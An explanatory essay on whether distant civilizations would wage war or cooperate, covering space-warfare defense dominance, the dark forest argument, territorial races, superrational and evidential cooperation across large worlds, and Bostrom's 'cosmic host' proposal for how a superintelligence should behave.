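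There may also be little to trade. In Foresight Institute's *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, Anders Sandberg, who studies very long-range futures, argues that shipping raw materials that far would cancel out the gains. He expects civilizations to trade information or services instead. But the civilization that sends its knowledge first has to wait 5 million years to see whether it gets anything back.

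### Would conquest pay?

Slow retaliation need not lead to war if space is defense-dominant, meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than taking it. In *War in Space*, a 2026 episode from 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin presents AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of this question. Millidge imagines a war between two equally advanced civilizations, one in the Milky Way and one in Andromeda, each able to use the energy of its whole galaxy. He assumes known physics and finds only three weapons worth considering: lasers, very fast projectiles and invasion ships.

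Lasers would strike without warning, because the first light to reach the target would be the beam. At the 10³⁵ watts Millidge assumes, a beam that put all its energy into Earth would deliver enough to blow the planet apart in about a thousandth of a second. But an attacker in Andromeda sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit after 5 million years, whereas a habitat that changes its speed by 1 kilometer per second at an unpredictable moment could be almost 17 light-years from where the attacker expects it.

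Millidge also seems to overstate how narrow the beam would be. He assumes mirrors thousands of kilometers across could focus light on a spot a few hundred kilometers wide. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique that makes some errors, argues that light spreads too much for that. By the standard formula, an infrared beam from a 5,000-kilometer mirror would be millions of kilometers wide on arrival. It would still destroy Earth in under an hour, but it would be poorly suited to searching empty space for small habitats.

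Projectiles traveling at close to the speed of light could carry sensors and steer toward moving targets. But they are slower than light, so the defender can see them coming. The table shows how much warning the defender gets, depending on where it first detects them.

| Where the defender detects the projectile | Warning at 90% of light speed | Warning at 99% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| At launch, 2.5 million light-years away | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |
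| 100,000 light-years away | 11,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 100 light-years away | 11 years | 1 year |
| One light-day away | 2.7 hours | 15 minutes |

The defender can blind a projectile's sensors with a laser and push it slightly off course instead of destroying it. Since space is nearly empty, the projectile will probably never hit anything. The anonymous critique objects that this takes more than a small push, and estimates that deflecting a billion-kilogram projectile takes about 10²⁰ joules. But accelerating that projectile to 90 percent of light speed takes more than 10²⁶ joules, so deflecting it still takes only about a millionth of the energy needed to launch it.

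Invading ships would have to slow down at the end of the journey. If they braked with rockets, they would have to carry the fuel all the way and then burn it for thousands of years in full view of the defender. Any ships that survived would face an entrenched civilization with its industry close by, while their own supplies were millions of years away.

Millidge therefore expects a careful civilization to spread out. It would take hydrogen from its stars and distribute it among billions of mobile habitats on irregular orbits, with spare sensors, hidden reserves and weapons for striking back. Even in peacetime, these habitats would use energy less efficiently than industry built around stars, and signal delays would limit how closely their computers could work together. But a civilization that stays concentrated gives up much of the defender's advantage.

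Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker spends a tenth of a galaxy's resources on a war, has a 20 percent chance of winning, and would find only 30 percent of the enemy's resources intact if it won. It spends 0.1 to gain an expected 0.06. Against a civilization clustered around its stars, it might spend 0.01 for a 90 percent chance of capturing 80 percent, an expected gain of 0.72. A defender that threatens to destroy everything before surrendering also makes conquest less profitable. Sandberg lists such scorched-earth strategies among the things that could stop wars in space.

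Impatience is also less of a reason to attack than to cheat. A civilization that withholds promised information saves the effort at once and faces the response 5 million years later. A conqueror must build its fleet first and then wait millions of years for the gains. If it discounts the future so heavily that retaliation doesn't worry it, it won't value those gains much either.

### Richer, stealthier and more destructive attackers

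Millidge assumes that the two sides are equal. The anonymous critique considers this circular, and civilizations that arose independently would be equal only by coincidence. One could be a billion years older than the other and control many galaxies. Suppose an attacker must spend 100 times as much as the defender to win. A civilization with 1,000 galaxies could then defeat one that puts its only galaxy entirely into defense, but it would use up 100 galaxies' worth of resources to gain one galaxy. An attacker that wanted territory would therefore lose more than it gained, but the weaker side would still have to worry about an attacker that wanted something else.

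Concealment is a more direct challenge to the idea that defense takes few resources. An attacker could keep its projectiles cold and dark and direct their waste heat away from the defender. If the defender detects them only a light-day away, it has hours to respond instead of millennia. But large objects moving at nearly the speed of light are very unusual between galaxies, and they should give off light when they hit dust near their destination. Millidge thinks detection favors the defender, though he doesn't consider this guaranteed.

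No one can rule out technology beyond present-day physics either. If wormholes were possible, a single hidden probe could carry one end into the defender's galaxy and let an army through. The defender could also use wormholes to move its own forces, so it isn't clear which side would gain. Millidge says the outcome would be unpredictable in that case.

Some attackers might value the destruction itself. Sandberg gives the example of a civilization that cares only about reducing suffering and believes that its neighbor causes a lot of it. Such a civilization might accept a war that uses up more resources than it could capture. It could probably achieve more by giving its neighbor resources in exchange for changing, but only if the two could agree on terms and check compliance across such a distance.

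The most serious objection concerns weapons that spread by themselves. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* lists several that might destroy a whole galactic civilization. Self-replicating machines could hunt down life from star to star. Vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space, would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Settling more star systems gives no protection against vacuum decay and creates more places where someone could start it. If each of 100 million independent star systems had a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of starting it, the average wait would be 10,000 years.

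Nobody knows whether most of these weapons are possible. The essay's author later put the chance that they are real and could destroy a galactic civilization at 20 to 70 percent, depending on the day. The calculation also assumes that the systems act independently. A commenter replied that a superintelligent AI would probably govern all of them by then and prevent such experiments. But it couldn't govern civilizations that arose elsewhere. Vacuum decay would be useless for conquest because it leaves nothing to capture, but an agent could threaten to trigger it or do so by accident. If vacuum decay is possible, a civilization could be destroyed even if defense dominance protects its borders.

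### The dark forest

The "dark forest" argument, named after a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, reaches a bleaker conclusion. It assumes that every civilization puts its survival first, and that civilizations keep expanding while the amount of matter stays the same. Civilizations can't be sure of each other's intentions, or of what others believe about theirs. A weak civilization may also advance fast enough to become dangerous. The safest policy is then to stay hidden and destroy any civilization that reveals itself, which would explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations.

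This is a version of the Hobbesian trap in which a first strike is assumed to carry almost no risk. Let h be the chance that the other civilization will destroy you if you leave it alone, and f the chance that attacking it leads to your own destruction. If survival is all that matters, you should strike only if h is greater than f. But f may not be close to zero, because part of the target may survive and strike back, and others may see the attack and retaliate. If ten other civilizations could see it, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of destroying the attacker, f would be nearly 10 percent. One participant in *Re: low profile*, an old mailing-list discussion, pointed out that the signs of a new civilization might be bait meant to expose whoever attacks it.

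*MAD with Aliens?* (2013) applies the lessons of the Cold War to such strikes and concludes that deterrence would probably work even against irrationally aggressive civilizations. But Sandberg thinks that mutually assured destruction fails at large enough scales. Both could be right, because a neighbor 50 light-years away can retaliate within a century, while retaliation from Andromeda would take millions of years.

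Distance also weakens the case for striking a civilization out of fear that it will make sudden technological progress. If observers in Andromeda saw a new civilization and fired at once, their beam would arrive 5 million years after the events they saw, and the target might have dispersed long before then. At 50 light-years, the beam would arrive 100 years after those events, probably too soon for the target to have spread out. The dark forest argument is therefore most convincing for close neighbors, at least one of which is young.

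That describes humanity fairly well, since nearly everything people value is on one planet with a predictable orbit. Millidge is somewhat reassured that life on Earth has been visible from afar for hundreds of millions of years and nobody has destroyed it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if life on Earth had been destroyed, humans would not be here to consider the question.

Traveling close to the speed of light could also make hiding attractive. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers civilizations that travel so fast that less than an hour passes on board for every year in the galaxy around them. By their own clocks, a dangerous rival could emerge very quickly, which gives them a strong motive to hide or strike first. But this applies only to civilizations that choose to travel that fast.

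Complete silence isn't always the best policy, even if some civilizations are hostile. *Game of active search for extraterrestrial intelligence* (2012) models a sender that doesn't know whether the listener is friendly or wants to exploit it. In the model, the sender's best policy is to send messages occasionally, at a rate roughly inversely proportional to the risk. That rate can be extremely low for each star, but there are so many stars that sending some messages is still justified.

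In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg himself said that war looks unlikely at some scales but not at others. In Earth orbit, everything is close together and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous. A target on Mars has months to move out of a missile's way. As civilizations get better at traveling between stars, individual star systems may become vulnerable again, while a war across a whole galaxy might take too long to organize. At the largest scales, the expansion of the universe keeps the sides apart. Millidge likewise thinks that attack and defense are much more evenly balanced within a galaxy than between galaxies.

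*What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (2024) gives a little support to the idea that communication delays help defenders. In its simulations, language models played alien civilizations, and militaristic ones declared war promptly when there was no delay. Delays gave their targets a chance to find allies or build up forces. This is weak evidence about real civilizations, because the models were playing roles.

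### Claiming territory first

If established civilizations are hard to dislodge, whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. *Against the Empire* (2008) notes that expansion takes vastly more resources when a colonizer must take occupied sites by war. Defense dominance therefore discourages wars between settled civilizations, but it also encourages each one to claim as much as it can before the others arrive.

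How much a civilization gains by hurrying depends on where its rivals start. The economist Robin Hanson estimates in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* (Overcoming Bias) that humanity's descendants would meet other expanding civilizations in roughly a billion years. The volume a civilization can reach grows with the cube of the time it has been expanding. A delay of 1,000 years in a billion would therefore reduce its territory by at most about three parts in a million, so it could spend centuries deciding how to expand and lose very little.

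Rivals on the same planet are in a very different position from distant civilizations. If two nations launch equally fast probes and one starts ten years earlier, its probes will reach every star first. Each nation then has a reason to launch before it has decided what its settlers should do or how to make the mission safe, and both may end up worse off than if both had waited. An early start is less decisive if technology is still improving. A probe traveling at 91 percent of light speed would overtake one at 90 percent with a ten-year lead after about 800 light-years, so the first nation to launch might keep only the stars closer than that.

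Nations could avoid this race by agreeing on who may settle which region, and the best time to do so is before anyone leaves. Sandberg points out that a signal can now travel between any two people within a seventh of a second, and that people may want to decide what should hold for all their descendants before distance makes coordination impossible. At present, a nation that discovered an unauthorized launch could respond in days. Once both sides had settled their regions, defense dominance would help protect the division without a court, because neither would gain by invading. A rising state on Earth can often demand better terms later, but a civilization that grew stronger in space might still lose more than it gained by taking its neighbor's territory.

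Other rules would be much harder to enforce after settlement. Hanson expects a strong world government to consider banning interstellar colonies, since independent colonies could undo its controls on population, competition and changing values. But if one group escaped the ban, it could keep expanding and make earlier enforcement pointless. A single violation could also defeat a ban on weapons that spread by themselves, with worse consequences. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* therefore calls for a system of government that can prevent such weapons before the first self-sustaining mission leaves, and for a long period of reflection beforehand. Its author admits that this sounds authoritarian.

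Rules that people lock in too early may be wrong, and a correction sent to Andromeda would take 2.5 million years to arrive. It is safer to lock in a few rules that settlers will have their own reasons to keep. A rule against taking occupied star systems is a good candidate, because every settlement benefits from secure borders. A detailed moral code would be riskier, since distant settlers who came to disagree with it could ignore it for millions of years before anyone could respond.

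## Is there reason to cooperate with agents one will never meet?

Two civilizations too far apart to exchange signals can't return a favor, punish a betrayal or even learn that the other exists. Some philosophers and AI researchers think such civilizations may still have a reason to cooperate, because agents that reason alike tend to make the same choices. The idea comes from a simpler case, in which the players are on the same planet but can't communicate.

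### Similar reasoners in a single game

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had friends and colleagues play a large one-shot version of the prisoner's dilemma. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) describes a simplified form with 20 players. Cooperating gives $2 to each of the other 19 players, while defecting gives $5 to the defector. Each player gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect, but a player always earns $5 more by defecting, whatever the others do.

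Hofstadter argued that if the players know they are all equally rational, they should cooperate. Any reasoning that leads one of them to cooperate will lead the others to do the same, so the choice is between $38 for everyone and $5 for everyone. He compared the players to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who work out the answer rather than choose it. He used the term "superrationality" for choosing on the assumption that similar reasoners will make the same choice. A player named Dennis can't do better with the rule "cooperate unless your name is Dennis", because similar players would make the same exception for themselves.

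Most players are less alike than this. Suppose that in a two-player game the other side makes the same choice as you with probability r, whichever choice you make. If you treat your own choice as evidence about the other's, you expect rR + (1 − r)S from cooperating and rP + (1 − r)T from defecting. Cooperating is at least as good when

r ≥ (T − S) / [(T − S) + (R − P)].

Let r be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as you. With the textbook payoffs, cooperating does at least as well as defecting if r is at least 5/7, or about 71 percent. At the fair between the Emacs and Vi clubs, r must be at least 90 percent, and if a betrayed player loses 100, it must be at least 98 percent. When r is 50 percent, you can't infer anything about the other player's choice from your own.

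In a larger group, cooperation can pay even when the players are less similar. In the 20-player game, a cooperator gives up $5 and gets $2 from each of the other cooperators. Cooperating is worthwhile if it raises the expected number of other cooperators by more than 2.5. That requires each of the other 19 players' chance of cooperating to rise by only about 13 percentage points.

### Evidence without influence

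Causal decision theorists, who judge a choice only by what it causes, reject this calculation. Your choice has no effect on the other player's, so defection is still the dominant strategy. On this view, cooperating would be evidence that the other player cooperates too, but it wouldn't cause them to.

Defenders of superrationality reply with the case of exact copies. Two identical, deterministic reasoners in identical situations can't make different choices, so neither can ever get T or S. The argument for defection therefore relies on comparisons with impossible outcomes. If this reasoning is convincing for exact copies, it should have some force for near-copies who differ only in, say, a childhood memory or the font of their instructions.

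Evidence can also mislead, though. In an example from Yudkowsky, chewing gum protects against throat abscesses, but many chewers have a gene that causes both abscesses and a liking for gum. As a result, 90 percent of chewers die of abscesses before they are 50, compared with 10 percent of non-chewers. Among people with the gene, 89 percent of chewers and 99 percent of non-chewers die this way. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 percent. Giving up gum because chewers die more often would be a mistake, and causal decision theorists think that cooperating with a similar player is the same mistake.

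Oesterheld gives two answers. The first is that the gene physically causes chewing, whereas two similar reasoners agree because they carry out the same reasoning, and some decision theories count only the second kind of link. The second is that someone who gives up gum after reading the study learns little about their genes, because the study already explains the decision. These answers have not settled the matter. In Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, a reliable predictor has put money in a closed box only if it expected you to leave a second, visible prize behind. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30 percent would take both the box and the prize, and 20 percent would take only the box. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both.

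A causal decision theorist can still accept part of the conclusion. An agent that expects someone to copy it tomorrow can commit today to cooperating with its copies, since the commitment will cause them to cooperate. But this gives it no reason to cooperate with agents elsewhere that came to resemble it independently.

Knowledge of the other players can remove the reason to cooperate, even for those who accept superrationality. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker who predicts players' replies almost perfectly tells you that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Your own choice is then no longer useful evidence about theirs, so you defect. The others hear similar predictions and defect too. They would also defect if they heard that everyone else was cooperating. An updateless player could avoid this by following the policy it would have chosen before it met the postal worker.

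Reciprocity requires knowing what the other side has done, but that knowledge removes a superrational player's reason to cooperate. This is one reason Oesterheld expects superrationality to matter little between people on Earth. They usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide, and few reason so similarly that one person's decision is strong evidence of another's. States have intelligence services and long records of each other's conduct, so they are probably even further from Hofstadter's case.

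### A universe with many similar reasoners

If the universe is very large or even infinite, it probably contains many agents who think about such problems much as people do. Oesterheld argues that superrationality becomes important again because there are so many of these agents and nobody on Earth knows what they have decided. Later writers call the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds.

In his example, an agent that cares only about reducing suffering lives in a region where little suffering remains. It can improve things by 1 according to its own values, or by 100 according to the values of distant agents who care about art, science and flourishing societies. Elsewhere, an agent that cares about art and interesting events has already produced most of what it wants, but many beings around it are in pain. It could relieve their pain with little loss to its own goals. If the two agents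 reason alike, each one's choice to serve the other's values is evidence that the other will do the same.

We can extend the example to see how much similarity it takes. Suppose that N distant agents share your values and another N hold different ones. Each can add a to its own values or b to the other side's. By deciding to help the other side, you raise the chance that each like-minded agent also helps by s, and the chance that each agent on the other side helps yours by d. Your values lose a through your own decision and expect to lose a further sNa through the decisions of like-minded agents, but they gain dNb. Helping is worthwhile if

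dNb > a + sNa.

If a is 1, b is 100, and s and d are both 1 percent, helping isn't quite worthwhile when N is 1, because your values would gain 1 and lose 1.01. When N is a billion, they gain a billion and lose about 10 million. In a large enough universe, your own sacrifice hardly matters, and helping is worthwhile roughly when d/s > a/b. The link to other agents can then be extremely weak, as long as it isn't too much weaker for agents with different values than for those who share yours.

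If d and s are equal, you should help whenever b is larger than a, which means giving your own values no priority. Oesterheld reaches a similar result for agents whose choices match perfectly. The number of agents who defect doesn't affect the calculation, because your decision is no evidence about theirs. You also don't need to help the same agents who help you. But the calculation does require agents to care about what happens in places they will never see, so someone who cares only about their own family or planet has nothing to gain.

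In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that the correlations are that even. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If d were less than 1 percent of s, helping would not be worthwhile in the example above, however many agents there were. He thinks this is a reason for people and early AI systems not to act on the argument, and probably for advanced ones too.

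### Dividing gains without talking

Even agents whose choices are strongly linked have to work out which actions count as cooperating. In an example from Oesterheld, three similar reasoners have different amounts of strawberry and vanilla cake and can send each other pieces, but can't communicate. Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry and has one cake of each kind. Player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla and has three vanilla cakes. Player 3 likes both equally and has one strawberry cake.

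In one plan, player 2 sends one vanilla cake to player 1 and two to player 3, and player 3 sends its strawberry cake to player 2. A second plan is the same except that player 1 also sends its strawberry cake to player 2. The table shows what each player's cakes are worth to it, counting a cake of its less preferred kind as 1.

| | No exchange | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 3 | 5 | 4 |
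| **Player 2** | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| **Player 3** | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Both plans are better for everyone than keeping the cakes, but player 1 does better under the first and player 2 under the second. Oesterheld proposes that all the players maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's values, with weights that favor nobody. With equal weights, the second plan has the higher total, 14 to 11. But the units are arbitrary. Multiplying player 1's values by ten would describe the same preferences, yet the first plan would then have the higher total, 56 to 50. So similar reasoners still need a shared idea of fairness, which they have to reach without communicating.

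Distant civilizations would also have to guess one another's preferences and resources. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) therefore treats the problem as bargaining with incomplete information about both. Distance does make coordination easier in some cases. If each agent's contribution to a value doesn't depend on what happens elsewhere, as with reducing suffering, each can do its part without a joint plan. That condition fails for a goal such as finding one proof of a theorem, because extra proofs add nothing.

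### What would change now?

Many of Oesterheld's practical recommendations would be reasonable even if there were no distant agents to cooperate with. He suggests promoting ordinary cooperation, tolerance of different values and moral reflection. He also wants to make sure that people's descendants, and any superintelligent AI they build, reason correctly about this kind of choice, since they will be better than we are at finding out what distant agents want.

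In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden looks for decisions that evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) would change today. He leaves most of them to future people, who will know more about other values and will be deciding what to do with large parts of the universe. His main recommendation for now concerns two groups of people who want to improve the long-term future. One tries mainly to bring about good things and the other to prevent very bad ones, especially suffering. He advises each group to help the other when doing so requires little sacrifice, to avoid doing it considerable harm, and to divide work partly by who is better at it.

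How much they should help depends on d/s. The argument for helping is nearly the same whatever one's values, which suggests that the ratio is close to 1, but a decision may be better evidence about people who are similar in every respect, including their values. Finnveden is very unsure, but guesses that his decisions are at least 10 percent as informative about people with different values as about those who share his. By the formula, he should then help the other group when the same effort would do more than ten times as much for its values as for his own.

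The effect on larger priorities is smaller. If humanity died out, other civilizations might settle some of the space it would have used, so someone who gave weight to their values would regard extinction as slightly less bad. But *Implications of ECL* estimates that about a third of that space would stay empty, and Finnveden would be surprised if alien values deserved more than half the weight of human ones. Even at half weight, extinction would lose about two thirds of the value (1 − 2/3 × 1/2).

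He thinks it may matter more to influence how future AI systems treat alien civilizations. But he thinks the argument has little relevance to the rivalry between the United States and China, which isn't mainly a contest between different values for the whole universe. He also suggests the argument could discourage premature commitments, since it is uncooperative to put everyone at risk by committing early to get better terms.

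### Bostrom's cosmic host

The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further and asks whether distant or more powerful agents might have rules that people should follow. His draft outline *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) uses "cosmic host" for whatever entity or group has the dominant preferences and agreements at the largest scale. Its members might be galactic civilizations, superintelligent AI systems, gods, or beings that run our world as a simulation. His argument, in condensed form, is as follows.

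1. A cosmic host probably exists.
2. It may have norms, and may care about what happens in places it doesn't control.
3. We would have prudential and moral reasons to respect those norms.
4. So we have reason to make any superintelligence we build a "good cosmic citizen", one that respects them.

The first premise could be true because the universe is infinite, there are many universes, we are in a simulation, or the host is divine. People might also create a member of the host themselves. The second premise could be true because advanced societies develop similar values, agree on rules when they meet, or choose their conduct by predicting one another's, as in superrational cooperation.

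We have a prudential reason to cooperate because the host may respond to our conduct. It could act in its own region according to how it predicts we will act in ours, or we could later come within its reach. There are also moral reasons that don't depend on reward, since the host's norms might be part of what morality is, or the host might know more about morality than we do. Bostrom also appeals to courtesy. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment wants the window open, a passenger strong enough to close it may still have reason to leave it open.

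The analogy leaves out a large difficulty, which is that the host, unlike the other passengers, hasn't said what it wants. An agent that has never met the host can't show it respect by obeying invented rules. Bostrom suggests that people imagine how their conduct would look to observers with other origins. Doing so may correct some bias, but it can't reveal the host's rules.

He guesses that a good cosmic citizen would be modest, lawful and cooperative, and would help to end conflicts among other members. It might keep some resources for its own purposes but wouldn't decide for itself how much its interests count. That might be settled by giving each civilization one vote, allotting votes in proportion to energy, or giving older civilizations extra votes. He also suggests that "Game theory may be morally suspect", because the host may judge how an agent reached its decision as well as the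 decision itself. If so, an agent that cooperated out of calculation might get less credit than one that was simply considerate.

Bostrom thinks the host would probably care less about a new superintelligence's exact goals than about whether it cooperates and whether modest resources would satisfy it. Human values do well by this test, since most people would prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1 percent chance of a hundred. He also guesses that the host would want people to build superintelligence, because a superintelligence could work out the host's norms and follow them. If so, the host would dislike delays that raised the risk of never building it. A leading developer's six-month pause to check its safety measures would carry less of this risk than a worldwide ban that might become permanent. But he thinks the host might accept some delay to make the system safe, and he notes that his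 paper doesn't weigh every relevant consideration.

### How strong are the assumptions?

The essay on the cosmic host cited earlier, published in March 2026, sets out five assumptions behind Bostrom's argument. They are that rationality is a good guide to alien minds, some civilizations can coordinate, those civilizations have stable preferences about the cosmos, some of those preferences give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence could discover them. Each assumption depends on the ones before it. If each had a 70 percent chance of being true given the previous ones, the chance that all five are true would be about 17 percent.

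The first weak point is the assumption that distant agents are rational. Animals can behave in ways that suit their environments without anything like human reasoning about what others will choose. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver argues that human cognition evolved recently and is not something evolution tends to produce. An alien society could be very capable without reasoning in a way that links its choices to ours.

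Advanced civilizations also might not expand. They might stay small because of limits on energy and coordination, hide from danger, or leave others alone on principle. But a civilization can expand even if only one group in it wants to and most of its society objects. This is a reason to think that powerful civilizations exist, but not to think that a norm exists. If only a small minority of advanced civilizations expand, others have less reason to treat their preferences as binding. And if those that expand can impose their will on weaker agents, people may have a prudential reason to obey them but a weaker moral one.

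The case for convergence relies on shared pressures. For example, civilizations that use AI advisers may all need to check and correct them, and so may end up with similar institutions. But AI systems that developed under very different conditions could still give different advice. Members of the host might also agree only on norms too general to guide anyone, such as avoiding needless conflict.

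In exploratory tests for the essay, language models chose between human welfare, reducing suffering and the supposed cosmic norms in 30 scenarios. Instructions that treated the host's existence as 90 percent likely moved several of Google's Gemini models toward the cosmic option, but had little such effect on most models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Most tests had only three runs, language models had written the scenarios, and the tests couldn't distinguish reasoning from pattern-matching. The results are therefore not evidence about whether a superintelligence would discover real norms.

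### Guesses that nobody can correct

An agent that helps a civilization it will never meet can't learn whether it has judged that civilization correctly, however long it keeps helping, because it can't start with a small favor and watch the response. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* notes that this kind of cooperation doesn't involve checking whether the other side cooperates, whereas trade between agents that can only predict each other usually does. The agents avoid the practical problem of verification, but they also lose the safeguard it provides.

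Similar reasoners may also make the same mistakes. Suppose that agents guess the other side's wishes correctly with probability g, and that a wrong guess does as much harm as a right one does good. The expected benefit b then shrinks to (2g − 1)b. If d/s is 10 percent and a correct guess would do 100 times as much good as serving one's own values, g must be above 55 percent for cooperation to be worthwhile. If it would do only 20 times as much good, g must be above 75 percent. That much confidence about the detailed wishes of unknown minds seems hard to justify, though it may be reasonable for a few very general wishes, such as the wish to avoid suffering.

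Distant agents can't exploit a cooperative agent whose conduct they never observe, but people nearby can exploit it by claiming to know what the distant agents want. A developer that hoped to build superintelligence quickly could claim that the host dislikes delay, and nobody could ask the host whether that was true. Acting on that guess is also dangerous, because people can't undo the creation of a superintelligence if the guess is wrong. Bostrom mentions the safer course of keeping resources available, and staying willing to use them well, until people either hear from the host or come closer to knowing what it knows.
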